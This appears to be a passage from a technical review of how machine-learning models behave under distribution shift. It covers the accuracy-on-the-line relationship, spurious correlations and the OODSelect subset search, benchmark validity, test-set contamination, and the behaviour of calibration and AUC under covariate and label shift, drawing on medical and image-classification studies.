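The two ImageNet models whose accuracies fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and from 56.5% to 44.0% on the recreated test set give a rough illustration. The line through them has $a=0.94$ and $b=-0.31$, and it predicts that a model with 70% accuracy on the old images will get 57.5% on the new ones. If that model gets 62% on the new images instead, its effective robustness is 4.5 points.

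Making a model worse can also produce a high value. If the better of the two models is changed to answer at random 32% of the time, its accuracy falls to 56.5% on the old images and 49.2% on the new ones, because random answers are almost never right with 1,000 classes. The model is now five points above the line, although it has lost over 20 points on both tests. Miller and colleagues describe this trick and recommend that researchers report both accuracies alongside any claim of robustness.

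Few of the methods designed for robustness have done much better than plain training, which minimises the average loss over all the training data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared eight such methods with plain training on DomainBed, their suite of seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one. Every method used the same network, the same image augmentation and 20 random choices of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

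When each method's settings were chosen on held-out data from the training domains, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best specialised method, which makes the network's internal features have similar means and covariances in every domain, averaged 67.2%. With the other two ways of choosing settings, no method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average either.

Plain training also beat the earlier published results. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) interprets this to mean that most of the reported gains came from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are more cautious because they used a larger network and stronger augmentation than most earlier work, and these changes might also improve some of the older methods.

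The averages obscure a large difference between methods on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which a digit's colour is linked to its label and the link changes between domains. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the hidden domain, plain training reached 58.5% accuracy, and a method that looks for features with a stable relation to the label reached 70.2%. Nobody has such data in practice, and without it both methods reached about 52%. A specialised method could therefore do better on this dataset, but choosing settings on the training domains did not find the ones it needed.

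### Whether the line makes spurious correlations rare

Many people have also concluded from these results that harmful spurious correlations are rare. A spurious correlation is a link between input and outcome that holds in the source data but fails or reverses elsewhere, such as a link between an animal and the background it usually appears against. Relying on such a link raises a model's ID accuracy and lowers its OOD accuracy. They argue that if these links were common, higher ID accuracy would go with lower OOD accuracy, but it goes with higher OOD accuracy instead.

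The first step of this argument is weaker than it looks. As a toy model, let $c$ be a model's accuracy from features that work everywhere, and let $s$ be what it gains from a spurious feature on the source and loses on the target. Ignoring the probit scale, ID accuracy is $c+s$ and OOD accuracy is $c-s$. Across a collection of models,

$$\text{Cov}(c+s,\;c-s)=\text{Var}(c)-\text{Var}(s)$$

The correlation is therefore positive whenever the models differ more in $c$ than in $s$, however large $s$ is. If every model gains 10 points from the spurious feature on the source and loses 10 on the target, every model's accuracy drops by 20 points and the correlation is +1. We can infer from a positive correlation that the models differ more in $c$ than in $s$, but not how much they all rely on the spurious feature.

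In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models on an existing version of the satellite dataset in which other researchers had linked the region of the world to the label, then tested them on the ordinary OOD images. Across more than 400 training runs, ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated when this link was the only change. The correlation turned negative only when they also corrupted training labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks until the networks fitted every corrupted label. When the networks did not fit all of the same corrupted labels, for example because training stopped early, the correlation was still positive but weaker. On Coloured MNIST, the correlation was similarly positive at low rates of label noise and negative at high rates.

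Sanyal and colleagues argue that a network has to use irrelevant details to memorise a wrong label. These details do little harm on new source data, but a shift that moves many of them in an unfavourable direction can overwhelm the useful features. For linear models, they prove that the probability of an error then grows with the number of irrelevant features in use. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the number of wrong labels to memorise grew with the dataset. A noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, and many models never fit their training data completely, so these experiments show how the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can reverse, but not that it often does.

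### Subsets on which better models do worse

The second step of the argument, that the correlation is positive, depends on averaging over the whole OOD test set. Suppose one group makes up 77% of the test set and another makes up 23%. One model gets 70% right in the larger group and 50% in the smaller one. A second model, with higher ID accuracy, gets 68% and 65%. The second model is better overall, by 67.3% to 65.4%, even though it is worse on the group that contains most of the cases.

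In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for groups of this kind with a procedure they call OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with different designs, starting weights and settings, and measured each model's ID accuracy. They also recorded whether each model classified each OOD case correctly. They then fixed a subset size $S$ and searched for the $S$ OOD cases on which the models' accuracy had the lowest correlation with their ID accuracy, after a probit transformation of both.

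Checking every subset is impossible, so the search gives each case a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The second term is a penalty that keeps the total weight near $S$. The search used 60% of the models, another 20% was used to choose among its results, and the reported correlations come from the remaining 20%.

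On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, the correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy depended on which photographs were used for the out-of-distribution test. Over all 6,122 photographs from a new camera location, the correlation was 0.89. Over a selected subset of 1,000, it was −0.77. The subset included partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the excluded photographs tended to look like the training data, with animals in the centre of the frame in daylight.

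The largest effect was in chest X-rays. The models were trained on four public collections to detect any abnormality, and the OOD cases came from a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on OOD data was about 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but it was negative on a subset of 55,000. Its exact size there is uncertain because Salaudeen and colleagues report both −0.60 and −0.46. On a subset of 30,000, it was −0.99.

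The table shows the largest subset in each dataset that reached a correlation of −0.3, the threshold that Salaudeen and colleagues chose. The last column uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, PACS tests models on sketches, and CivilComments contains online comments that models classify as toxic or not.

| Dataset | OOD cases | Correlation, all cases | Subset size | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
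|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

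Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions. That is true for the X-rays and the comments, but not for PACS or for hospital 5, where the sign flips, so a few models with extreme accuracies probably produced the negative correlation there. Even for the 1,000 Terra Incognita photographs, the rank correlation was only −0.22.

Outliers may also explain why Camelyon17, which showed no clear linear trend in the earlier study, has correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 here. A few models that perform badly everywhere can produce a high correlation even when the good models are widely scattered. At hospital 5, the rank correlation over all the images was 0.48.

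A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the accuracy gap. It could be −0.99 whether the best models scored 20 points below the weakest on the subset or only one point below.

### Whether the search manufactures its findings

Salaudeen and colleagues give several reasons to think the negative correlations are not just a product of searching thousands of images for them. The correlation persisted in models the search never used, so it did not depend only on accidents of particular models. For the X-rays, it weakened but remained negative even when the two sets of models had entirely different designs. Random subsets nearly always kept the positive correlation (0.89 for 1,000 Terra Incognita photographs), so small sample size does not explain the negative ones. The procedure selected subsets of different sizes separately, yet they overlapped much more than they would by chance. In PACS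 the search found very little, which suggests that it cannot produce a negative correlation in every dataset.

As another control, Salaudeen and colleagues looked at the cases that the most models got wrong. These generally had a correlation near zero, so the researchers conclude that their subsets are more than collections of hard or mislabelled images. This control is less convincing than the others because it can miss mislabelled images. In a task with two classes, a model is marked correct on a mislabelled image exactly when it is wrong about the true class. Better models therefore score lower on these images, including models that the search never used. Weak models are often marked correct on them, so many of these images will not be among those that nearly every model misses.

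Different labelling conventions would have the same effect. The X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines, so a model that learns the source's convention very well may make more errors on the target's labels. This is concept shift, and it can happen without any misleading feature in the image. Running the search on held-out source data would help to separate the explanations, because a shift cannot cause negative subsets that appear there.

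The medical records give some support to the idea that the selected X-rays have something in common. The share of images free of abnormalities hardly differed, at about 38% of all the OOD images and 39% of the selected ones. But a category of less common conditions of the lining of the lungs rose from 61% to 68%, and sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differed significantly. These differences are modest and do not identify what misled the models. When Salaudeen and colleagues used vision-language models to describe what distinguished the selected images in other datasets, the descriptions were inconsistent.

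There is good evidence that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on some large groups of X-rays, at least by the labels in the target data. This matters to a hospital whose patients resemble those groups. The evidence that spurious correlations are the cause, as the paper's title claims, is weaker.

### Benchmarks that cannot show the benefit

Methods designed to remove spurious correlations gained almost nothing in DomainBed, which is odd if such correlations are common. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) suggest that the benchmarks are at fault. Ignoring a spurious feature improves a model's test score only if using that feature lowers accuracy on the test data. They derive conditions under which a shift reliably makes using the feature harmful, and show that ID and OOD accuracy should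 not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. Most popular benchmarks do have this correlation, so Salaudeen and colleagues consider them misspecified for evaluating methods that remove spurious correlations.

An earlier paper by Salaudeen et al., *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the condition more concretely: the non-causal links must reverse or become much less informative in the target data. If cows stand on grass in the training photographs, for example, the test needs many cows on sand and perhaps camels on grass. If the test only had slightly fewer cows on grass, a model that relies on the grass would still score well.

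Researchers risk circularity if they discard every benchmark on which plain training does well, because no result could then count against the specialised methods. The reversal condition avoids this problem in principle because it doesn't depend on how any method performs. In natural images, however, nobody has a list of the spurious features, so researchers have to use the correlation itself as the test. This test is imperfect because a shift can be strong enough to do harm but too weak to reverse the correlation. In the satellite experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, the correlation was positive even though the spurious link was there by design.

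A benchmark where accuracy on new data has a linear relationship with accuracy on familiar data can still be good for targeted validation, even if it cannot show whether a training method removes spurious correlations. Benchmarks built to measure reliance on spurious features can disagree about which methods work best. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared the worst-group accuracy of 22 methods across several of these benchmarks. The best method on Waterbirds, which shows birds against misleading backgrounds, was the second-worst on NICO++. Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should make plain training fail on some groups, give different methods different scores, and agree with benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty.

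Bell and colleagues measure how much spurious correlation contributes to a benchmark's difficulty by comparing a model trained normally with one trained to give small groups more weight. Their measure, $K$, is the logarithm of how many times more probable the correct labels in the worst group are under the reweighted model than under the normal one. $K$ was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which suggests that spurious correlation accounts for much of the difficulty of Waterbirds but little of that of NICO++. The ImageNetBG benchmark met none of the three requirements. Bell and colleagues advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of one's own data.

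Removing reliance on spurious features can also lower accuracy on ordinary images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports fine-tuning two vision-language models on increasing proportions of images in which a spurious feature suggests the wrong answer. Accuracy rose on other images of this kind, including those with kinds of spurious correlation absent from the fine-tuning data, but fell on ordinary images. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often each kind of image appears in use.

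### Several OOD test sets

Even a sound OOD test covers only one shift, and users will encounter others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* whether a language model that does unusually well on one OOD test set also does unusually well on another. The task was natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on at most 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI. During training, they repeatedly measured accuracy on that dataset and on seven others.

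Two OOD accuracies can rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted the accuracy on each OOD set $d$ at each point $t$ in training from the ID accuracy at that point, and kept the remainder:

$$e^{d}_t=\text{acc}^{d}_t-g^{d}(\text{acc}^{\text{ID}}_t),\qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2}=\text{corr}(e^{d_1},e^{d_2})$$

The remainder $e^d_t$ is much like effective robustness, except that the baseline $g^d$ comes from stages of training instead of from many different models. The correlation between two such remainders is called a partial correlation.

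No stable pattern emerged. The same two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones. This is compatible with accuracy on the line, because the method subtracts the part of OOD accuracy that ID accuracy predicts. But it calls into question whether the rest reflects a general property called robustness that one test set could measure.

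Accuracy also varies widely between datasets. After training on SNLI, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 96.1% on that dataset and 86.0% on MNLI, but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The largest OLMo2 model did better than OPT on PAWS, scoring 69.6%, but worse on SciTail, a dataset of science questions, where it scored 60.7% and OPT scored 76.8%. Testing the two models on only one of these datasets would have given the wrong ranking for the other.

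Boglioni and colleagues used small fine-tuning runs with three repetitions, and some results varied widely between repetitions. The largest OLMo2 model averaged 87.4% on MNLI after training on it, with a spread of 12 points either way. That much noise makes it hard to find a stable pattern even if there is one. They also studied only one task and no model above 32 billion parameters.

Recent work on other kinds of data gives mixed results. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that predict the paths of road users. One test held out the driving scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users and removed those road users from the scenes. The distance between predicted and real end points rose by 20% to 23% for each model, and the models' ranking on this measure stayed the same. But the top two models changed places when ranked by their rate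 of missed predictions. Because the study covered only four models, each trained once, it is at most weak evidence that rankings are stable.

In *Rethinking GA²Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed regions from the training data of 40 tabular datasets, searching for regions that would make prediction hard, and tested models on the missing cases. Their own model, which adds up smooth curves for single features and pairs of features, lost significantly less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. Smooth curves continue sensibly across a gap in the data more often than the step-shaped predictions of decision trees do. For this kind of shift, the type of model can therefore matter beyond its in-distribution accuracy.

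### When the training data cover much of the web

All of this assumes that we know which data are in-distribution. This is clear for a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, because it has no other training data. Large language models and vision-language models, however, first train on text and images from much of the web. Researchers who then fine-tune them usually call the fine-tuning data in-distribution and everything else out-of-distribution, even though some of that other data may have been in the earlier training data.

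Earlier training can change the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on CIFAR-10 and its recreations without further training. Nothing in that training favoured the original test set, and the networks lost less accuracy on the recreations than the line for ordinary CIFAR-10 models predicted, though they still lost some. This suggests that the usual drop comes partly from training on the source data and partly from the recreated images being harder for current methods.

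*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2025) points out that test sets from the ImageNet years were designed to differ completely in style from the training data. Sketches, for example, tested whether a network that had seen only photographs could generalise. A model trained on web images has probably seen many sketches, so its high accuracy on them may be in-distribution accuracy.

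The same doubt applies to one of the OODSelect results. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models on the selected subsets without fine-tuning, the negative correlations disappeared, and the lowest correlation was 0.62, for VLCS. They do not interpret this as robustness, because the ID data and the subsets may both be unfamiliar to these models, or may both have been in their training data.

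The most direct form of the problem is test-set contamination, in which the test items themselves are in the training data. If a model has memorised a share $m$ of the items and gets a share $a$ of the others right, its measured accuracy is

$$m+(1-m)\,a$$

If a model with a true accuracy of 60% has memorised a quarter of the test items, it scores 70% and outranks an uncontaminated model that scores 65%. Boglioni and colleagues checked their language models for contamination with two detection methods. They found the results inconclusive in most cases, but saw no sign that the models had memorised the test sets outright. OLMo2's training data are public, but searching such a large collection was harder than they had expected.

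A model cannot have memorised test items written after its training ended. (Tests on past events have a related problem, temporal leakage.) A drop in accuracy from old items to new ones is still hard to interpret, because the new items may be harder, as the recreated ImageNet images seem to have been.

One way to separate the effect of contamination from a change in difficulty is to include a model whose training ended before the old items were published. Suppose such a model scores 58% on the old items and 54% on the new ones, while a later model scores 70% and 56%. The first model's 4-point drop reflects difficulty alone. The later model drops 14 points, so contamination could explain about 10 of them, provided the change in difficulty affects both models equally.

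New items may also be in-distribution. A model cannot have memorised a newly written arithmetic problem, but if the problem resembles thousands in the training data, it comes from almost the same distribution. A test of out-of-distribution accuracy needs kinds of items that the training data lack. When a model is trained on much of the web, few people outside its developer can check what the data contain.

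## Calibration and discrimination under shift

Accuracy measures how often a model is correct, but many people who use a model act on its probabilities. By the end of the period studied, the heart surgery model EuroSCORE could still help a surgeon judge which of two patients was at higher risk, but it no longer estimated either patient's risk reliably. A shift can make a model's probabilities less accurate without affecting how well it ranks cases, or the reverse. Which happens depends largely on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs.

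### Measuring the two properties

A model $f$ is perfectly calibrated on a distribution if, for every probability $\alpha$ that it returns,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=\alpha]=\alpha$$

When a model is calibrated, 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk have the outcome. Calibration is defined over a particular distribution, so a model can be calibrated on $P$ and badly miscalibrated on $Q$.

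Discrimination concerns only the order of the scores. Let $X_1$ be the inputs of a random case with the outcome and $X_0$ those of a random case without it. Then

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(f(X_1)>f(X_0)\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}P\big(f(X_1)=f(X_0)\big)$$

A user turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that score at or below it. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve.

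The most popular measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by their stated probability, then compares the average stated probability $\bar{p}_m$ in each bin with the observed frequency $\bar{y}_m$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar{y}_m-\bar{p}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. For a classifier with many classes, researchers usually look only at its confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the class it chose, and compare that with its accuracy.

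*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta et al., 2025) points out that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins and is unreliable on small test sets. Suppose a model forecasts a probability of 60% for 100 cases, of which 80 have the outcome, and 80% for another 100, of which 60 have it. With ten equal bins, its ECE is 0.20. With two, both groups fall into the upper bin, where the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. Small test sets can also make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. If such a model forecasts 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, with ten cases at each level, its ECE with ten bins averages about 0.10 by chance alone. Reducing that to 0.01 takes 1,000 cases at each level. The Brier score needs no bins, but it combines calibration with discrimination and has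 to be decomposed to separate them.

### Either one without the other

A forecaster who gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but, as Flores and colleagues remark, useless for guiding decisions. The AUC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) report a very similar result in *CALIBER*, where they trained a language model to state its confidence before working on a maths problem. The ECE was only 0.023, but the AUC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones was 0.508. The model solved 82.8% of the problems. Stating 82.8% every time would give a Brier score of 0.142, and the model's score was 0.143, so it had apparently learned little more than its average success rate.

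Calibration can also fail while discrimination stays the same. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) note in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the curve and its area unchanged. Halving every probability is one example. A clinic that orders further tests above a 10% risk would then miss every patient whose original score was between 10% and 20%. Roberts and colleagues warn that a model can therefore have a good AUC on new data even when its threshold no longer works there.

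### Causes, effects and the mix of patients

van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains when to expect each kind of failure. Case-mix is the medical term for the kinds of patients a clinic sees. van Amsterdam defines a shift in case-mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same. A prognosis usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol, so this shift is a covariate shift. A diagnosis usually infers a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms, so there it is a label shift.

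Take prognosis first, and suppose that $f(x)=P(Y{=}1\mid x)$ at every input. Covariate shift leaves $P(Y\mid X)$ alone, so on the target distribution

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[Y\mid f(X)=\alpha]=\mathbb{E}_Q\big[P(Y{=}1\mid X)\,\big|\,f(X)=\alpha\big]=\alpha$$

and the model is still perfectly calibrated, as long as the target contains no inputs that were absent from the source. The AUC has no such protection. Imagine a model that correctly gives low-risk patients a 10% risk and high-risk patients a 60% risk. In a general practice where half the patients are high-risk, its AUC is 0.77. In a hospital where 90% are, it is 0.59, because most comparisons there are between two high-risk patients whom the model cannot tell apart. What it tells each patient is as true as before.

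The assumption about $f$ is stronger than perfect calibration as defined above. In the same general practice, 35% of patients have the outcome, so a model that predicts 35% for everyone is perfectly calibrated there. In the hospital the rate is 55%, so its predictions are 20 points too low. Both this model and one that predicts the correct risk for each kind of patient would pass a calibration check on source data, so passing doesn't guarantee calibration elsewhere, even under pure covariate shift.

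For diagnosis, by contrast, label shift changes calibration but not discrimination. It doesn't change $P(X\mid Y)$, so the distribution of scores stays the same among sick patients and among healthy patients. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC depend only on these two distributions, so they stay the same too. The predicted probabilities, however, become wrong. In van Amsterdam's simulated example, 20% of people at a screening clinic have the disease, compared with 50% in hospital. The prior odds of disease therefore rise fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1, and so do each patient's odds given their symptoms. A predicted risk of 20%, which is odds of 1:4, should therefore be 50% in hospital.

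| Stated at the screening clinic | Correct in hospital |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 94% |

### Correcting for a new prevalence

Someone who knows the new prevalence can repair the diagnostic model without retraining it. If $k$ is the factor by which the prior odds have changed, the corrected probability is

$$p'=\frac{kp}{kp+1-p}$$

*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) shows that the usual prevalence adjustment is exactly Bayes' rule, and so assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. Flores and colleagues add that the original scores must be meaningful as probabilities. A model that was overconfident at the screening clinic will still be overconfident after the adjustment.

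The correction does harm under covariate shift. In the prognostic example, prevalence rises from 35% to 55%, which would give $k=2.27$. Applying the correction would raise a correct prediction of 10% to 20%, and one of 60% to 77%. Both kinds of shift can produce the same rise in prevalence, so the rise alone does not show whether to correct.

*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* nevertheless partly defends adjusting prognostic predictions too. In its model, an outcome has several causes, and the marker captures only some of them. When the causes are positively correlated, which is probably common according to the paper, carrying over sensitivity and specificity loses less information than carrying over the predicted risks. For example, if unrecorded causes of a disease have become more common, the old probabilities are too low, and an upward correction could help.

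### The evidence from heart disease models

To test the theory, van Amsterdam used a published review of prediction models for cardiovascular disease. It had the necessary information for 342 models and 1,170 later validations of them. For each validation, van Amsterdam calculated how much the AUC had changed relative to its original distance above chance:

$$\delta=\frac{\text{AUC}_1-\text{AUC}_0}{\text{AUC}_0-0.5}$$

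For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 is a change of −20%. If the theory is right, $\delta$ should vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. Its variance was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1).

This supports the theory less than the narrow interval suggests. Only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, and these covered just 11 models, so a few unusual results could change the ratio a great deal. The diagnostic models may also have been retested in clinics more like the ones they came from, which would keep their AUC stable for a different reason. The review contained no quantitative data on calibration, so it could not test the prediction that prognostic models should stay calibrated.

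van Amsterdam also draws a lesson for reading validation studies. People usually find it reassuring when a model's AUC and calibration both hold up in a new clinic. van Amsterdam argues that this proves the two clinics were not meaningfully different, and that it is better evidence of robustness when one measure holds and the other moves. As advice this is sensible, but "proves" is too strong. In the example with two risk groups, a practice with 27% high-risk patients has the same AUC of 0.77 as the practice with 50%, and the model is perfectly calibrated in both, although the outcome rates are 24% and 35%. van Amsterdam's own footnote describes another case in which changes to the AUC cancel out.

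### Imperfect models and mixed causes

Real models never match $P(Y{=}1\mid x)$ everywhere. Let $\xi(x)$ be the gap between the model's probability and the true one for inputs $x$. The average gap on a target is

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[\xi(X)]$$

so it changes with the mix of patients even if $P(Y\mid X)$ doesn't. A model that is right about younger patients and 10 points too high for older ones has an average gap of one point where 10% of patients are old, and six points where 60% are.

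*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) found this kind of deterioration in six groups of surgical patients. Models were better calibrated when they had been developed on patients more similar to the target group, with rank correlations of 0.80 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. This does not contradict the theorem, because the groups differed in their outcomes as well as their inputs. The results suggest that a prognostic model's calibration may not carry over to very different patients.

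Sometimes the hospital itself affects the outcome. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts which patients will stay in hospital unusually long after aortic surgery. At a second hospital, the model still discriminated very well but underestimated the risk, with actual odds roughly five times the predicted odds. Because this is prognosis, van Amsterdam's argument implies that calibration should have held and discrimination might have changed. Differences in discharge policy and aftercare between the hospitals are a likely reason for the miscalibration. Such differences would be concept shift, which van Amsterdam's definition of case-mix excludes.

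The inputs and the outcome can also share a cause. In van Amsterdam's example, a model predicts lung cancer from yellow fingers, and smoking causes both. Suppose half of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have yellow fingers, and 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer. If the share of smokers rises from 20% to 50%, the risk for someone with clean fingers doubles from 2% to 4%, so a model calibrated before the shift is no longer calibrated. The share of people with yellow fingers rises from 36% to 46% among cancer patients and from 11% to 25% among people without cancer, so sensitivity and specificity change too.

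Many diagnostic models use both causes and effects of a disease as inputs, such as a patient's age and symptoms. Diseases also vary in severity, and a hospital may see more advanced cases, which are easier to detect. van Amsterdam cites reviews in which the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests varied with prevalence. One suggestion is for developers to use only causes as inputs if they need stable calibration, or only effects if they need stable discrimination. But leaving out informative inputs can make predictions worse everywhere, which may outweigh the benefit of making the model's flaws easier to foresee.

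### Recalibrating image classifiers

Neural networks tend to be overconfident even without a shift. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang et al., 2026) found that a network's ECE reaches its minimum early in training and then rises while accuracy barely improves. For one network on CIFAR-10, the minimum came at the 60th of 200 passes through the data.

The standard remedy is to recalibrate the finished model on held-out cases. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw class scores $z$ by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

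$$\hat{p}=\text{softmax}(z/T)$$

With two classes, temperature scaling with $T=2$ lowers a confidence of 95% to 81%, but it never changes the predicted class. Isotonic regression is more flexible and maps the predicted probabilities through a non-decreasing step function fitted to the observed frequencies.

Both methods fit their correction to source data. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on the source and 70% of the time on the target, with the same average confidence on both. Temperature scaling will bring that average to about 90%, which is about 20 points too high on the target. Xie and colleagues credit Ovadia and colleagues with showing in 2019 that such recalibration does poorly under shift, and much work since then has tried to improve on it.

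Roschewitz and colleagues compared many of these attempts on eight tasks, including identifying animals in wildlife camera photos and reading mammograms, chest X-rays and tissue slides. The shifts were natural, such as a change of scanner or country. They trained 420 models, some from scratch and some from large networks that other groups had pretrained on broad collections of images. The pretrained models were consistently better calibrated under shift, whichever recalibration method was applied afterwards. Based on a further comparison, the researchers attributed this to the pretraining rather than the networks' larger size.

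Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, which had nothing to do with the task, to the images used for recalibration. They added about one for every ten ordinary images and labelled each as equally likely to belong to any class. Calibration under shift improved on every dataset, including the medical ones, for single models trained from scratch. Plain temperature scaling with these photographs did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed specifically for shifts.

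Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, $T$, so it cannot use the textures to learn to recognise unfamiliar images. Adding them can only raise $T$, which makes the model less confident about everything. This improves calibration on the target, where the model was overconfident, but worsens it on the source. In the example above, an average confidence of 80% would be 10 points off on both, instead of correct on the source and 20 points off on the target. Roschewitz and colleagues saw a trade-off of this kind on five of the eight datasets. A hospital that uses a model mostly on patients like those in its training data could therefore end up with worse probabilities.

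Ensembles, which here averaged the predictions of three models, improved calibration on both source and target. Recalibrating the models before averaging worked better under shift than recalibrating the average, though the reverse was often true on the source. Adding the texture images usually made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging already lowers confidence where the models disagree, and a further reduction overshoots. Ensembles of pretrained models with ordinary temperature scaling gave the best results overall.

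Changing the training also improved calibration in models that were not recalibrated afterwards. Label smoothing trains a network towards targets slightly below 100%, and entropy regularisation penalises very confident predictions. Together they halved the ECE under shift on two of the photograph datasets. Once Roschewitz and colleagues recalibrated the models, no training method was consistently better than standard training.

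### Choosing a calibration method from source data

The ranking of models by accuracy often carries over from source to target. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ranking of calibration methods does too, using models that link images to text, applied to retinal photographs, chest X-rays and tissue slides. For each pretrained model, they ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on the source data and again on data from elsewhere, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones.

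Over 30 such comparisons, the average correlation was −0.06. Seventeen correlations were negative and 13 were positive, and none of the positive ones was statistically significant. The lack of significance means little on its own, because with only seven methods, at least 18 of the 21 pairs of methods must be in the same order in both rankings before an ordinary two-sided test finds a significant positive correlation. The average is more informative, because a strong tendency for good methods to stay good would have pulled it well above zero. However, the 30 comparisons share models and datasets, so they amount to fewer than 30 independent tests.

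Sharifdeen and colleagues did not try adding unrelated images, so their result is compatible with the consistent benefit that Roschewitz and colleagues found from adding them. Their result still means there is little reason to expect the best-calibrated method on source data to be the best calibrated on target data.

### Confidence stated by language models

A language model can report how sure it is of an answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to do so on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Five of them had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The worst scored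 0.367. The models' makers have since released newer ones.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That is a fragile claim, since it ties with the supposed winner to three decimal places and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Their results by type of question are more useful here. Some questions asked about things no model could have looked up, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The stronger models tended to state 25% for these but were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. The worst model was also slightly underconfident on these questions, but severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. Its average calibration would therefore change if users asked a different mix of questions, even if its behaviour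 on each type stayed the same.

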